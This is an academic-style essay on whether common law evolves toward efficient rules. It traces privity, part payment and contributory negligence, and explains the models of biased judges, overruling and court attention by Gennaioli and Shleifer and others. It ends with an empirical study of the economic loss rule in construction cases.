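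English and American courts took the case to mean that a careless manufacturer generally owed nothing to people who hadn't bought the product directly from him, but they soon began to make exceptions. In 1852 New York's highest court held a medicine dealer liable to a woman who had swallowed belladonna, a poison, from a jar he had labelled as dandelion extract. She had bought it through other sellers, but the court distinguished *Winterbottom*, reasoning that a mislabelled poison puts human life in imminent danger.

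This left courts to decide which products were dangerous enough. The New York court refused to extend the exception to a flywheel on a circular saw in 1870, or to a steam boiler that exploded in 1873. It later extended the exception to a painter's scaffold in 1882 and a large coffee urn in 1909, though a coffee urn does not seem more dangerous than a boiler.

Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer and was hurt when a wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and could have found the defect by inspecting it. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), Cardozo, then a judge on the New York court, held Buick liable. He reasoned that the exception covered anything likely to endanger people if made carelessly. He also remarked that under the old rule Buick owed a duty only to the dealer, the one person almost certain not to use the car.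 The chief judge dissented because he thought the decision contradicted what courts had often said about ordinary carriages.

Other courts followed over several decades, including the House of Lords in 1932, in the case of the snail in the ginger beer, and the highest court of Massachusetts in 1946. Most American states have since gone further and made manufacturers liable for many defects even if they took care, and a British statute of 1987 does the same.

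Judges were mainly responsible for removing the privity bar, in cases that injured people brought. This fits poorly with the theory that repeat players get the rules they want, since manufacturers had a lasting interest in the bar and most victims didn't. Priest's model fits better. As factories sold more powerful machines to strangers, the bar denied compensation to more people with serious injuries, so they and their lawyers had more at stake in challenging it. The change also resembles Hathaway's evolutionary path dependence, because judges developed a general rule from an exception for poison.

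The 74 years between *Winterbottom* and *MacPherson* probably overstate how long the courts kept a bad rule. A buyer in 1842 could often inspect a coach or deal directly with its maker, so the rule may have done less harm then than it did once dealers were selling cars. The boiler case is better evidence of delay, because the exception for dangerous things already existed and the court had a clear chance to apply it more than forty years before *MacPherson*.

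### Part payment: four centuries of a passing remark

*Pinnel's Case* (1602) concerned a debt of £8 10s due on 11 November 1600. The debtor, Cole, said that he had paid a little over £5 on 1 October and that Pinnel had accepted this in full settlement. The judges remarked that paying a smaller sum on the due date cannot settle a larger debt. A horse, a hawk or a robe could settle it, because the creditor might value it more than the money, and so could early payment. Cole had paid early, but he lost because his lawyers had pleaded the settlement incorrectly. The remark about part payment on the due date was therefore unnecessary to the decision and, strictly, not binding.

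It became law anyway, as later courts repeated it. The House of Lords finally had to decide the point in *Foakes v Beer* (1884). John Foakes owed Julia Beer about £2,090 under a court judgment. She promised to take no further proceedings if he paid £500 at once and the rest in instalments. He paid the whole debt, and she then demanded interest. The Lords ruled for her. Lord Selborne, who gave the leading speech, relied heavily on how long lawyers had accepted the old doctrine.

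Lord Blackburn disagreed and had prepared an opinion in favour of Foakes, arguing that business people accept part payment every day because prompt money may be worth more to them than a right to the whole debt. His colleagues weren't convinced, so he decided not to dissent formally, but he published his reasons. Later judges who read them would know that an experienced commercial judge thought the rule was wrong, even though the court's vote was unanimous.

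The rule can prevent useful bargains. Suppose a debtor owes 1,000 and is close to bankruptcy. His family will lend him 600 if that settles the debt, while a lawsuit would get the creditor only 300. Both sides gain from settling at 600, but the family may refuse to help if the creditor can still sue for the other 400. The rule can also protect creditors. In 1965 the Court of Appeal used it to help a small building firm that had accepted £300 for a debt of £482, because its customers knew it was desperate for cash. Courts could deal with such pressure directly, without refusing to enforce honest settlements.

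Parties with good legal advice can easily avoid the problem by signing a formal deed or adding some trivial item to the payment. The rule therefore mostly affects people who don't know about it, and few of them can afford to take a small debt to the highest court. Rubin's model predicts this for a rule that wastes little money in each dispute.

The courts have also left the part-payment rule alone because it is tied to other parts of the law. Bell (2013), in *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, argues that the scope for changing a rule depends on how many other parts of the law rest on it. The part-payment rule follows from the doctrine that a promise needs something in return to be binding, so a court that abolished the rule would face questions about many other promises. Judges have preferred to work around it. In 1947 an English judge revived an old principle that can stop a creditor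 from going back on a promise if the debtor has relied on it and going back would be unfair.

The UK Supreme Court had a chance to reconsider *Foakes v Beer* in *MWB v Rock* (2018). Rock Advertising had fallen behind on the fees for offices that MWB managed. It claimed that an MWB credit controller had agreed by telephone to a new payment schedule. The new schedule was worth slightly less to MWB because it delayed payment. The Court of Appeal thought MWB still benefited, because it would probably recover its money and keep a customer. The Supreme Court instead decided the case on the ground that the contract allowed changes only in writing.

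In 2018, Lord Sumption said that *Foakes v Beer* was "probably ripe for re-examination", but that this should wait for a larger panel and a case whose outcome depended on it. Anything the court said about it in the 2018 case would have been a passing remark. That is a sensible way to treat precedent, but the rule itself began as a passing remark by less careful judges in *Pinnel's Case*, and it is still part of English law.

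Legislatures have found it easier than courts to remove the rule that part payment cannot settle a whole debt. India's Contract Act of 1872 lets a creditor accept part payment as full settlement, Ontario passed a similar statute soon after *Foakes v Beer*, and New York's statutes allow such settlements if they are in writing. These statutes suggest that change is feasible in England, where an official committee recommended abolishing the rule in 1937 but Parliament did not act. Whether keeping the rule is a failure by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard depends on how many settlements it prevents, which is hard to measure because settlements that were never reached leave no record.

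### Contributory negligence and the wait for legislators

In 1809 an English court refused to compensate a rider who fell when he hit a pole that a man had left across part of a road while repairing his house. The rider had been going too fast at dusk, and the court held that he could have avoided the pole by taking ordinary care. This became the rule of contributory negligence, under which a victim whose own carelessness helped to cause the accident recovers nothing. A victim who was 10% to blame for a loss of 100,000 gets nothing under this rule, but he gets 90,000 under comparative fault, which has replaced it in most places.

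The old rule of contributory negligence looks much more unfair than inefficient. In the standard economic model, courts know how much care each side should take, so the person working on his house moves the pole to avoid liability. Riders know they will bear any loss that still happens, so they slow down. Comparative fault gives both sides the same incentives as contributory negligence does. The two rules can differ when courts make mistakes or people misjudge the risks, but economists have no simple proof that contributory negligence is more wasteful. Its survival is therefore weak evidence against the claim that the law tends toward efficiency, and stronger evidence against the claim that courts remove unfair rules.

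Judges softened the rule without abandoning it. They let a careless victim recover if the defendant had the last clear chance to avoid the accident, and juries sometimes ignored a victim's small mistakes. Both practices helped some victims and reduced the pressure for a new rule.

Legislatures did most of the replacing. Congress adopted comparative fault for injured railway workers in 1908, Mississippi adopted it generally in 1910, and the British Parliament did so in 1945. Only a handful of American states had followed by the mid-1960s, but 46 had by the early 1990s. In about a dozen states the highest court made the change, including Florida's in 1973 and California's in 1975.

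The 46 states agree that the old rule should go but disagree about what should replace it. In some, a victim who was 90% to blame still recovers a tenth of his loss, while in most he recovers nothing once his share of the blame reaches half or, depending on the state, exceeds half. Because so many states changed in a short period, after watching others change, their agreement is weaker evidence than 46 independent judgments would be. Their experience does show that a state can switch without its courts or insurers collapsing.

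Maryland's highest court considered all this in *Coleman v Soccer Association of Columbia* (2013). James Coleman, a volunteer football coach, jumped and grabbed the crossbar of an unanchored goal, which fell and crushed part of his face. A jury found that both the association and Coleman had been negligent, so he received nothing.

The court kept the rule by five votes to two. The majority relied on the court's refusal to change the rule in 1983, and on the many bills to replace it that the state legislature had considered and failed to pass. In the majority's view, the failure of those bills showed that the legislature wanted to keep the rule. They did not defend it as the best one available. The dissenting judges compared the rule to a dinosaur that still roamed Maryland. They replied that courts had created the rule and could remove it, and that a bill can fail for many reasons.

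The litigants had done everything that selective litigation requires. They brought a serious injury, a clear legal question and a well-tested alternative to a court with the power to adopt it. The judges left the matter to legislators, who could leave it alone because the courts already had a rule. Insurers and business groups opposed the bills, and future accident victims can't organise to support them because they don't yet know they will be victims.

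The contributory negligence bar survives in Maryland, Virginia, North Carolina and Alabama. It also survives in part in Washington, DC, where a law the council passed in 2016 lets pedestrians and cyclists who were not mostly to blame recover from drivers. Cyclists, unlike most future accident victims, already had organisations to lobby for them.

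## 2007: Gennaioli and Shleifer on biased judges who improve the law on average

In most of the models so far, judges decide at random or follow one another. In "The Evolution of Common Law" (2007), Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer gave judges opinions to test Cardozo's belief that judges with different leanings together produce good law. They found that he was right on average, provided that judges change the law by distinguishing earlier cases and that doing so takes them little effort.

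In Gennaioli and Shleifer's model, judges are biased toward one side or the other, and changing a rule takes effort. As evidence of bias, they cite studies of politically sensitive cases and of sentencing, where judges punish the same crime very differently. Their evidence on commercial disputes is weaker. They note that companies' share prices react sharply on the day a court rules, but this shows only that investors couldn't predict the ruling, which could also happen if the judges were unbiased and the law was difficult.

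### A rule about dogs

An unleashed dog bites a passer-by, who sues the owner. Leashing a dog is a burden, so under Hand's test the owner was negligent only if a leash would have reduced the risk enough to justify that burden. In the model this depends on how aggressive the dog is and how crowded the place is, each measured from 0 to 1, with every level equally common. A leash is justified if the two numbers add up to at least 1. A dog with an aggressiveness of 0.7 should wear one in a street with a crowding of 0.4, but not in a field with a crowding of 0.1.

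In the first case to reach an appeal court, nobody raises crowding, so the judge makes a rule about aggressiveness alone. He chooses a threshold, A, and holds owners liable if their dogs are at least that aggressive. Damages are high enough that any owner who would be liable uses a leash.

Every such rule makes mistakes. If A is 0.8, a dog at 0.7 can run loose in a busy market, while a dog at 0.9 has to wear a leash in an empty field. The share of encounters in which a dog should be on a leash but isn't is A²/2, and the share in which it wears one needlessly is (1 − A)²/2. The loss from the rule is

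L(A) = (1/2)[A² + λ(1 − A)²]

where λ is the cost of a needless leash relative to the cost of a missing one. When λ = 1, the two mistakes are equally bad and the loss is simply the share of encounters that the rule gets wrong.

All the judges dislike both mistakes but disagree about which is worse. With λ = 1, an unbiased judge chooses a threshold of 0.5, which gets 25% of encounters wrong. A pro-owner judge worries more about needless leashes and might choose 0.8, while a pro-victim judge might choose 0.2. Either threshold gets 34% of encounters wrong.

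### The second judge adds a fact

In a later case, someone does raise the question of crowding. The judge can leave the precedent alone or distinguish it at a personal cost of k. If he distinguishes it, the first judge's line between calmer and more aggressive dogs stays in place, but he can set a crowding threshold for the dogs on each side.

Suppose that λ = 1, the first judge was pro-owner and chose 0.8, and the second is pro-victim and would have chosen 0.2. The second judge makes owners of the calmer dogs liable wherever crowding is at least 0.36, and owners of the most aggressive dogs liable wherever it is at least 0.04. The loss falls from 0.34 to 0.23.

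In effect, the second judge solves two smaller copies of the first judge's problem. If the first threshold was A_i, a dog below it never needs a leash where crowding is under 1 − A_i. The only doubtful cases lie in a square with sides of length A_i, so the mistakes there shrink by a factor of A_i². For the more aggressive dogs, they shrink by a factor of (1 − A_i)². If the second judge's own preferred threshold is A_j, the loss becomes

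[A_i² + (1 − A_i)²] × L(A_j)

or 0.68 × 0.34 in this example.

The second rule is still biased. Under the first rule, 32 of every 34 mistakes are missing leashes, while under the second, about 22 of every 23 are needless leashes. The improvement comes entirely from the new fact, because a pro-victim judge who only changed the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 would have left the loss at 0.34.

### When a distinction makes the law worse

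With λ = 1, distinguishing can't increase the loss, however biased the second judge is, but it can when one mistake is more serious than the other. Suppose a needless leash is only half as serious as a missing one, so λ = 0.5. An extreme pro-victim judge sets A at 0, and every dog has to wear a leash. Half the leashes are needless, for a loss of 0.25. An extreme pro-owner judge then accepts the precedent but adds that owners are liable only at a level of crowding that no place reaches, so no dog wears a leash. The rule is still wrong half the time, but every mistake is now a missing leash, and the loss rises to 0.50.

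Gennaioli and Shleifer give a less extreme example in the 2005 version of the paper, where the second fact is whether the victim provoked the dog. Suppose every dog is either a pit bull or a golden retriever. Pit bulls are so dangerous that their owners should always be liable, but a retriever's owner should be excused if the victim kicked it. The first judge dislikes dogs and makes all owners liable. Later, a retriever bites a man who kicked it. An efficient judge would excuse only the owners of provoked retrievers, but a judge who dislikes people excuses the owners of provoked pit bulls too. The new rule may do more harm than the old one. It is also final, because no relevant facts remain for a later judge to add.

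The effort of changing a rule can make this worse. The efficient judge sees only a small flaw in the old rule and may decide that correcting it is too much work. The judge who dislikes people wants a rule much further from the old one, so he makes the change. Gennaioli and Shleifer conclude, "Selection works the wrong way". They mean the selection of which judges change the law, whereas Rubin and Priest had worried about which cases reach court.

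### The Cardozo theorem

The law is certain to reach the best available rule only if all judges are unbiased, k is small and λ = 1. When λ differs from 1, even unbiased judges can fail to reach it because of mild path dependence: the first judge doesn't plan for facts that later courts will consider. With λ = 0.5, an unbiased first judge chooses a threshold of one-third, which is the best rule on aggressiveness alone. But once crowding matters too, a first threshold of 0.5 would have been better, since it divides the dogs evenly. A second unbiased judge who has to build on one-third ends up with a loss of about 0.093, compared with 0.083 if the first threshold had been 0.5.

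Some disagreement among judges can help, because it gives them a reason to act. If each judge gives the two mistakes weights that add up to 1, the second judge gains

(1/2)[(A_i − A_j)² + 2A_i(1 − A_i)A_j(1 − A_j)]

by distinguishing, and he does so if this is more than k. The first term measures how much he disagrees with the precedent, and the second measures how much he values the new fact for its own sake. Suppose that λ = 1 and k is 0.1. If all judges are unbiased, the second gains only about 0.06 and leaves the rule alone, so it gets 25% of encounters wrong forever. If half the judges are at 0.2 and half at 0.8, the first rule is worse and gets 34% wrong. But a judge from the other camp gains about 0.21 by distinguishing it, and once he has done so, the rule gets only 23% wrong.

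Gennaioli and Shleifer's main result, which they named the Cardozo theorem, is that legal change improves the law on average when k is low. The loss formula shows why. If the second judge always distinguishes and comes from the same pool as the first, L(A_j) on average equals the loss from the first rule. The formula multiplies L(A_j) by A_i² + (1 − A_i)², which is below 1 unless the first judge was completely extreme, so the average loss falls.

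With λ = 0.5, and with judges who are equally likely to prefer 0.2 or 0.8, the possible histories look like this:

| First judge | Second judge | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-victim | Pro-victim | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Pro-victim | Pro-owner | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Pro-owner | Pro-victim | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Pro-owner | Pro-owner | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.26 | 0.17 |

The law gets worse in one of the four histories, and nothing in the model later corrects it. The theorem therefore supports the claim that the law improves on average, but it doesn't predict that courts will reach the best rule or that different jurisdictions will agree. Cardozo expected judges' eccentricities to balance one another, but in this model the last judge's bias remains intact in a more detailed rule.

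### Judges who overrule

The result depends on judges keeping the earlier rule and adding to it. In the companion paper, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *Overruling and the instability of law*, let judges discard the old threshold and choose their own, with aggressiveness still the only fact they can use. A judge overrules if

(A_i − A_j)²/2 ≥ k

so he acts only if the existing rule is far enough from the one he wants. With λ = 1 and judges at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the law can behave in three ways. If k is above 0.18, the first rule lasts forever. If k is between 0.045 and 0.18, pro-owner and pro-victim judges keep overruling each other, unless an unbiased judge happened to come first. If k is below 0.045, all three types overrule one another and the law never settles.

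Overruling doesn't improve the law even on average. If an unbiased judge dislikes a biased precedent enough to overrule it, a biased judge dislikes the unbiased precedent just as much and will overrule that. The expected loss is the same as if one randomly chosen judge had set the rule permanently. Overruling is arguably worse in practice, because people must also cope with a rule that keeps changing.

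The paper cites political science studies of the US Supreme Court that are consistent with this. They found that the Court tends to overrule precedents that conflict with its political orientation, and that the justices furthest from the centre are the most likely to vote against precedent. A justice who voted against a new rule usually keeps voting against it after it becomes law.

The law can still converge on the efficient rule if unbiased judges find it easier than biased ones to change the law, perhaps because they are abler and their colleagues respect them more. Suppose the effort of overruling lowers an unbiased judge's utility by 0.03 and a biased judge's by 0.06. An unbiased judge gains 0.045 by replacing a threshold of 0.8 with 0.5, so he overrules. A biased judge would gain the same 0.045 by changing it back, which is less than 0.06, so the threshold stays at 0.5. A few unbiased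 judges are enough for the law to converge. But if the biased judges prefer thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, they would gain 0.08 by changing the rule back, and the rule would keep swinging. Gennaioli and Shleifer also admit that in some areas of law the most biased judges may well be the most active.

Judges who think ahead might moderate their rulings to make them last. Suppose the biased judges are completely extreme, at 0 and 1, and k is 0.02. An unbiased judge will then tolerate any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7, so a pro-victim judge could choose 0.3 instead of 0, which would cut the loss from 0.50 to 0.29. But he would be choosing a threshold he likes less, which is worthwhile for him only if an unbiased judge is likely to hear the next case. In the paper's two-period model, at least 56% of the judges would have to be unbiased for him to moderate, even if he cared as much about the next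 ruling as about his own.

Selective litigation doesn't make overruling improve the law either. Litigants often know which way an appeal court leans. A dog owner who has lost under an efficient rule will appeal if the court now favours owners, and a victim who has lost under a bad rule won't appeal to a court that favours it. Good and bad rules are then equally likely to be challenged, so the advantage that Rubin and Priest relied on disappears. As in Priest's model, the two sides fight if they disagree enough about the odds, but here a bad rule doesn't raise the stakes. Since dogs bite many people, some litigant will eventually present a good enough argument for the court to adopt the rule it wants, so the law swings as much as it would if overruling took no effort.

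This result assumes that litigants care mainly about the present case. If they also care a good deal about future cases, the unequal stakes in Rubin's model apply again and reduce the swings. Even then, someone will eventually challenge an efficient rule before a hostile court.

Gennaioli and Shleifer conclude that appeal courts, especially British ones, may be wise to prefer distinguishing to overruling. Their two models don't quite prove this, because judges in them can't choose between the two methods, and only the judges who distinguish have a new fact to work with. A judge who overruled the old threshold and took crowding into account could also improve the law.

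### Small steps

Fernandez and Ponzetto (2010), in *Stare Decisis*, showed that the law can improve without any new facts if large changes cost judges more than small ones. A judge has to write an opinion that makes his decision look consistent with earlier ones, and this gets harder the further he departs from them. Each judge therefore moves the threshold only part of the way toward the one he prefers:

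new A = (c × old A + A_j) / (1 + c)

where c measures how quickly the cost of a change rises with its size. If c is 4, each judge moves the threshold a fifth of the way. A pro-victim judge at 0.2 who inherits a threshold of 0.8 moves it to 0.68, and another like him moves it to about 0.58.

The rule keeps moving, but it stays much closer to the middle than the judges' preferences. If each judge is equally likely to prefer a threshold of 0.2 or 0.8, the actual threshold is typically about 0.1 away from 0.5 in the long run, compared with 0.3 for each judge's preference. With λ = 1, the average loss falls from 0.34 to 0.26, close to the 0.25 that an unbiased judge would achieve. Cardozo's balancing does work in this model, because each rule is a weighted average of the preferences of every judge so far.

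Gennaioli and Shleifer had analysed the same equation in their overruling paper and reached a gloomier conclusion. They agree with Fernandez and Ponzetto on the mathematics but define convergence differently. Fernandez and Ponzetto say the law converges if it tends to move closer to the efficient rule, while Gennaioli and Shleifer require it to settle there, which happens only if every judge is unbiased.

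Small steps can't remove a shared bias, and neither could Cardozo's averaging. If half of the judges were at 0.5 and half at 0.9, the threshold would fluctuate around 0.7 and the rule would give the wrong result in about 29% of encounters.

Fernandez and Ponzetto apply the same reasoning to analogies between areas of law. In 1896 New York's highest court held a steamboat company as responsible to its passengers as an innkeeper is to his guests, reasoning that a steamer was for practical purposes a floating inn. Such analogies make the law steadier, because more judges' views go into each rule, but they also pull both rules away from where they should be. Suppose the best threshold is 0.3 in one area and 0.7 in the other, and judges in each area give a quarter of their respect for precedent to the other area's rule. With c at 4, the thresholds settle on average at about 0.43 and 0.57. An analogy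 is therefore worthwhile only if the two areas need similar rules.

Once courts can observe the second fact, Fernandez and Ponzetto let judges weigh the two facts together, as Hand's formula does, instead of setting a fixed threshold for each. A judge can then remove some mistakes without creating others, and all the judges want to do this. The law reaches the perfect rule in small steps and stays there. Disagreement among judges speeds this up, while making the law hard to change, which helped when judges had only one fact, now only delays the improvement.

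### Courts that ration their attention

The law can also stop short of the best rule even when judges are unbiased. Baker and Mezzetti (2010), in *A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence*, modelled a court that wants only to get cases right but has limited time. Possible cases lie on a line from 0 to 1. Conduct should be allowed only below some point on the line, but the court doesn't know where that point is. It can learn the right answer by investigating a case fully, which uses resources worth C, or it can decide by comparing the case with earlier ones. A wrong decision causes a loss of L.

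The court never investigates every doubtful case. If a case is very similar to one it has already investigated, the chance of a mistake is too small to justify the work. In the middle of the doubtful range, a guess is wrong about half the time, so the expected loss is L/2. If the burden of investigating is smaller than that, the court keeps learning until it finds the right point. If it is larger, the court investigates only as long as the answer will help enough with later cases. That benefit shrinks with the doubtful range, so the court eventually stops investigating and draws a line through the middle of what remains.

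Suppose a mistake costs 100 and the court values a loss in the next period at 95% of the same loss today. If an investigation costs 60, the court stops investigating once the doubtful range covers about 4% of all possible cases. If it costs 100, the court stops at about 21%. If it costs 300, the court never investigates.

While the court is still learning, it will sometimes treat like cases differently. Baker and Mezzetti give the example of accidents in a sand pit. The court has held an owner with a broken fence liable to small children, and has excused an owner with a tall fence from liability to drunken teenagers. Based on the first decision, it would hold an owner with a fairly good fence liable to a ten-year-old. Then it investigates a case in which some eleven-year-olds climbed such a fence, and decides that the owner should not be liable. It will now excuse the owner in the ten-year-old's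 case too. The court has changed its answer because it learned something, though to the losing side the change looks like inconsistency. In the 2012 version of the paper, Baker and Mezzetti add that such reversals become less likely as the court learns more.

The model could explain why courts reasonably leave some rules crude. In contract law, a person who accepts an offer by post is bound as soon as he sends the letter. Courts have made very few exceptions, although the rule must sometimes fit badly. Baker and Mezzetti suggest that mistakes here do little harm, because anyone who dislikes the rule can write a different one into the offer. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, such a rule isn't a failure if the effort of refining it would outweigh the benefit. But this explanation assumes that courts give the public's losses as much weight as their own work. Real judges do the work themselves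 while other people bear most of the losses, so judges may well stop investigating too early.

### Judges who want mistakes, and facts that don't matter

The Cardozo theorem relies on every judge disliking every mistake, even if he dislikes some much more than others, because more information improves the law only if judges want to use it to be accurate. Consider a judge who barely minds requiring needless leashes. He still won't require one for a calm dog in a quiet place, where one is never worth its cost. If he inherits a threshold of 0.5 and λ = 1, his distinction leaves the loss at about 0.25. But a judge who simply wants dog owners to lose would use the same opportunity to make them all liable, which raises the loss to 0.50.

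The theorem also assumes that the facts judges add are relevant. Fernandez and Ponzetto examined what happens if a judge can distinguish a case on a fact unrelated to the risk, such as the dog's colour. Suppose that a pro-victim judge at 0.2 inherits a threshold of 0.8 and has no evidence about crowding. Strict precedent prevents him from moving the threshold. He dislikes the random mistakes that would result if liability varied with colour, but he can set the colour requirement so that every dog meets it and all owners become liable. He prefers that to a threshold of 0.8, although it raises the loss from 0.34 to 0.50. Later judges can't bring aggressiveness back into the rule, because the precedents have already dealt with it. If judges are polarised enough and distinguishing cases takes little enough effort, the law always ends up with everyone liable or nobody liable.

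Since real case law is seldom that extreme, Fernandez and Ponzetto reject the assumption that precedent binds so strictly. In their model, a judge can use an irrelevant distinction to move a rule in any direction, but a large move is hard to justify. This seems closer to how courts behave. In the 1950s, American courts began to hold manufacturers strictly liable to consumers through separate exceptions for soap, hair dye, dog food and fish food. Fish food is no more dangerous than many products the old rule still covered, but each exception made the next one easier to defend. By 1965, strict liability had become the prevailing view.

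In that instance, arbitrary distinctions were steps toward a general rule, but they can also remain as exceptions. A 1999 Rhode Island decision set different rules for homeowners and commercial plaintiffs in construction cases, and Fernandez and Ponzetto doubt that efficiency justifies such distinctions. We can't learn from the theorem how often judges add facts that matter, which is partly why Shleifer and two colleagues later studied what courts had decided in construction disputes.

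## 2010 to 2026: tests of convergence on court decisions

Counting who wins at trial would be the simplest way to find out where the law is heading, but *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) argued that such counts are almost useless as evidence about the law, because most disputes settle and the few that go to trial are unusual. If people bitten by dogs won 30% of their trials in 1970 and 60% in 2000, for example, that would by this argument be very weak evidence that the courts had moved in their favour.

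They pictured each dispute as a point on a line from careful to careless conduct. The legal standard is another point on the line, and the plaintiff should win if the defendant's conduct falls on the careless side of it. Both sides know the standard, but each misjudges the conduct a little. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the conduct falls exactly on the standard, which gives her a 50% chance of winning. The defendant thinks his conduct was more careful by one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical error, and puts her chance at 16%. A gap of 34 points is often wide enough for a trial. If the two sides disagree by the same distance about a case far to the careful side of the standard, they might put her chance at about 2% and 0.1%, so they settle.

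Trials therefore come mostly from close cases, and plaintiffs win about half of them whatever the legal standard is. If the courts adopted a rule that favored dog owners much more, many victims would settle for less or drop their claims. A different set of cases would then be close, and victims would still win about half of the trials.

Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), accept that tried cases are unrepresentative. In one study they describe, experts reviewed the files of medical malpractice claims. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. Most studies find a plaintiff win rate at trial other than the 50% that the selection model predicts, although Chang and William Hubbard found "strongly suggestive evidence" for the model in about half a million Taiwanese observations.

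Klerman and Lee reject the conclusion that nothing about the law can be inferred from win rates. Priest and Klein assumed that 99% of American disputes settle because only 1% reach trial, but judges dispose of many of the others without a trial. The true settlement rate is nearer two-thirds. Plenty of one-sided cases therefore reach a judgment, and a change in the win rate often reflects a change in the law. The size of the legal change is hard to infer, though, because Gelbach (2016) shows that almost any win rate is possible even if both sides predict the outcome very accurately.

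Researchers can avoid much of this problem by reading what appeal courts say. A written opinion states the rule the court applied, whoever won.

### The leaking window

In 2010, Niblett, Posner and Shleifer used court decisions to test the convergence claim, which Posner had proposed in 1973. They chose a rule about when someone can sue in tort for losing money.

Suppose a builder installs windows carelessly and rain gets in. The owner can sue him in tort if the water ruins her furniture, but not if she only has to pay someone to refit the windows, because that loss is purely economic. Lawyers call this the economic loss rule. She may still be able to sue for breach of contract. The rule's modern form dates from a 1965 California case in which a truck with defective brakes overturned without hurting the driver or damaging anyone else's property. The court limited the owner to his rights under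 the seller's warranty. Courts began applying the rule to buildings in the 1970s.

An owner usually sues in tort because she has a weak contract claim or none at all. She may have bought the house from its first owner and so have no contract with the builder, or she may have missed a deadline in the contract.

The economic argument for refusing her is that people who can make a contract know their own interests better than a judge does. Suppose a guarantee against leaks would add 800 to the price of a house, and a buyer expects leaks to cost her 300. She would rather have the cheaper house without the guarantee. If courts let every buyer sue in tort anyway, the builder has to charge her for protection she didn't want, unless she and the builder take the trouble to exclude it. Posner relied on this reasoning as a judge in 1990, when he called tort law "a superfluous and inapt tool" for commercial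 disputes.

Economists can still disagree about exactly which version of the rule is efficient, so the study considered three views:

- On the strict view, courts should apply the rule without exceptions. If they are converging on it, they should use fewer exceptions of every kind.
- On the middle view, they should allow the exceptions that nearly all states accept. These cover fraud, losses that come with an injury or damage to other property, duties imposed by statute, and an architect's duty to the main building contractor. Courts should gradually drop all other exceptions.
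- On the broad view, the efficient answer depends on details of each case that a researcher can't see. This predicts no particular trend.

The authors call an exception idiosyncratic if a few courts accept it and others reject it. Some states make builders liable in tort to homeowners for careless work alone. Others apply the economic loss rule only to businesses, or waive it when the plaintiff has no contract claim left. A 1965 New Jersey case shows the appeal of the last exception. A man bought a defective carpet from a dealer who then went out of business, which made the dealer's warranty worthless. The court let him recover from the manufacturer. For every building case in which a court used an idiosyncratic exception, the authors found a similar case in which a court had applied the rule.

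### Toward the rule and away again

A search of a legal database for state appeal decisions up to the end of 2005 produced 1,171 cases. Removing trial decisions and cases unrelated to construction, and separating cases that contained several disputes, gave a sample of 461 disputes dating from 1970 onward.

| What the court did | Disputes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Applied the economic loss rule | 290 | 63% |
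| Used a generally recognised exception | 114 | 25% |
| Used an idiosyncratic exception | 57 | 12% |

Courts therefore followed the middle view about 88% of the time. That is a lot of agreement, but convergence requires the share to grow. For about twenty years it seemed to be growing, as the use of exceptions fell through the 1970s and 1980s to a low in the early 1990s, but then their use rose again. Idiosyncratic exceptions had fallen to about 10% of cases by the mid-1990s and increased over the last decade of the study. According to the paper, the same study written ten years earlier would have reported that the law had converged on the middle view.

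This suggests that a rule may change even after it has been steady for a while. The construction industry changed little over the period, so the paper identified no new conditions that could explain why courts would abandon an efficient rule.

States also diverged. Colorado's courts held that a builder owes homeowners a duty in tort, while courts in neighbouring Utah rejected that duty in a very similar case. Virginia sided with builders, while West Virginia and Maryland made exceptions for homeowners. In 1999 Florida's highest court let a home buyer sue an engineer who had failed to spot structural defects, contrary to earlier Florida decisions.

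The five states with the most cases differed almost as much:

| State | Disputes | Share with any exception | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 34 | 53% | Falling |
| Florida | 47 | 40% | Rising sharply |
| Ohio | 32 | 38% | Not reported |
| Illinois | 56 | 32% | Rising |
| New York | 44 | 16% | Rising |

The authors treat these different trends as evidence against convergence. The law was certainly not settling, but the table is less clear about whether courts were coming to agree. California used exceptions most and was cutting back, while New York used them least and was adding more, so those two states were moving closer together. The figures also include accepted exceptions such as fraud, and a state whose builders commit more fraud will use that exception more often even if its rule is the same as other states'.

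### Why exceptions came back

As courts blocked more negligence claims, plaintiffs' lawyers brought fewer of them and more claims for fraud and negligent misrepresentation, which the rule was less likely to stop. This shift explains some of the increase in recognised exceptions, but not the increase in idiosyncratic ones. If inventive lawyers had caused that increase, courts would have been accepting new exceptions, but they were mostly accepting old ones that other courts had already rejected.

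Sympathy seems to have played a small part. Courts used idiosyncratic exceptions in 18% of disputes between a weak plaintiff, such as a homeowner or small builder, and a strong defendant, such as a manufacturer. They did so in only 7% of disputes between two strong parties. But the figure was also 18% when a strong plaintiff sued a weak defendant, though there were only 34 such disputes. Courts were also more generous to plaintiffs without a written contract. Together, the strength of the parties and the presence of a written contract account for only about 2% of the variation in the use of idiosyncratic exceptions.

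These results don't fit well with the theory that repeat players shape the law in their favor. Builders and manufacturers have a lasting interest in a strict rule, while most homeowners sue only once. If the companies had been steering the law, exceptions should have kept declining after the early 1990s. Rubin and Bailey's theory about plaintiffs' lawyers would predict the increase but would not easily explain the decline before it.

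The US Supreme Court had endorsed a strict version of the rule in 1986, in a case about faulty turbines on four supertankers. State courts didn't have to follow the decision, because it concerned federal shipping law. The study's abstract lists this kind of nonbinding federal precedent among the influences on the law, but the detailed results give weaker support for that claim. Exceptions had been declining for at least a decade before the decision, and it didn't speed up the decline. Plaintiffs lost in 76% of the later cases that cited it and in 63% of those that didn't. That may be because judges who had already decided against a plaintiff cited the Supreme Court for support.

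The authors also compared states by region, economic growth, construction growth, how they choose judges, and the judges' politics. None of these explained the differences. The result on politics matters for models in which the law swings because judges are biased, since politics is the most obvious measure of bias. Judges could still favor builders or homeowners for reasons unrelated to party politics.

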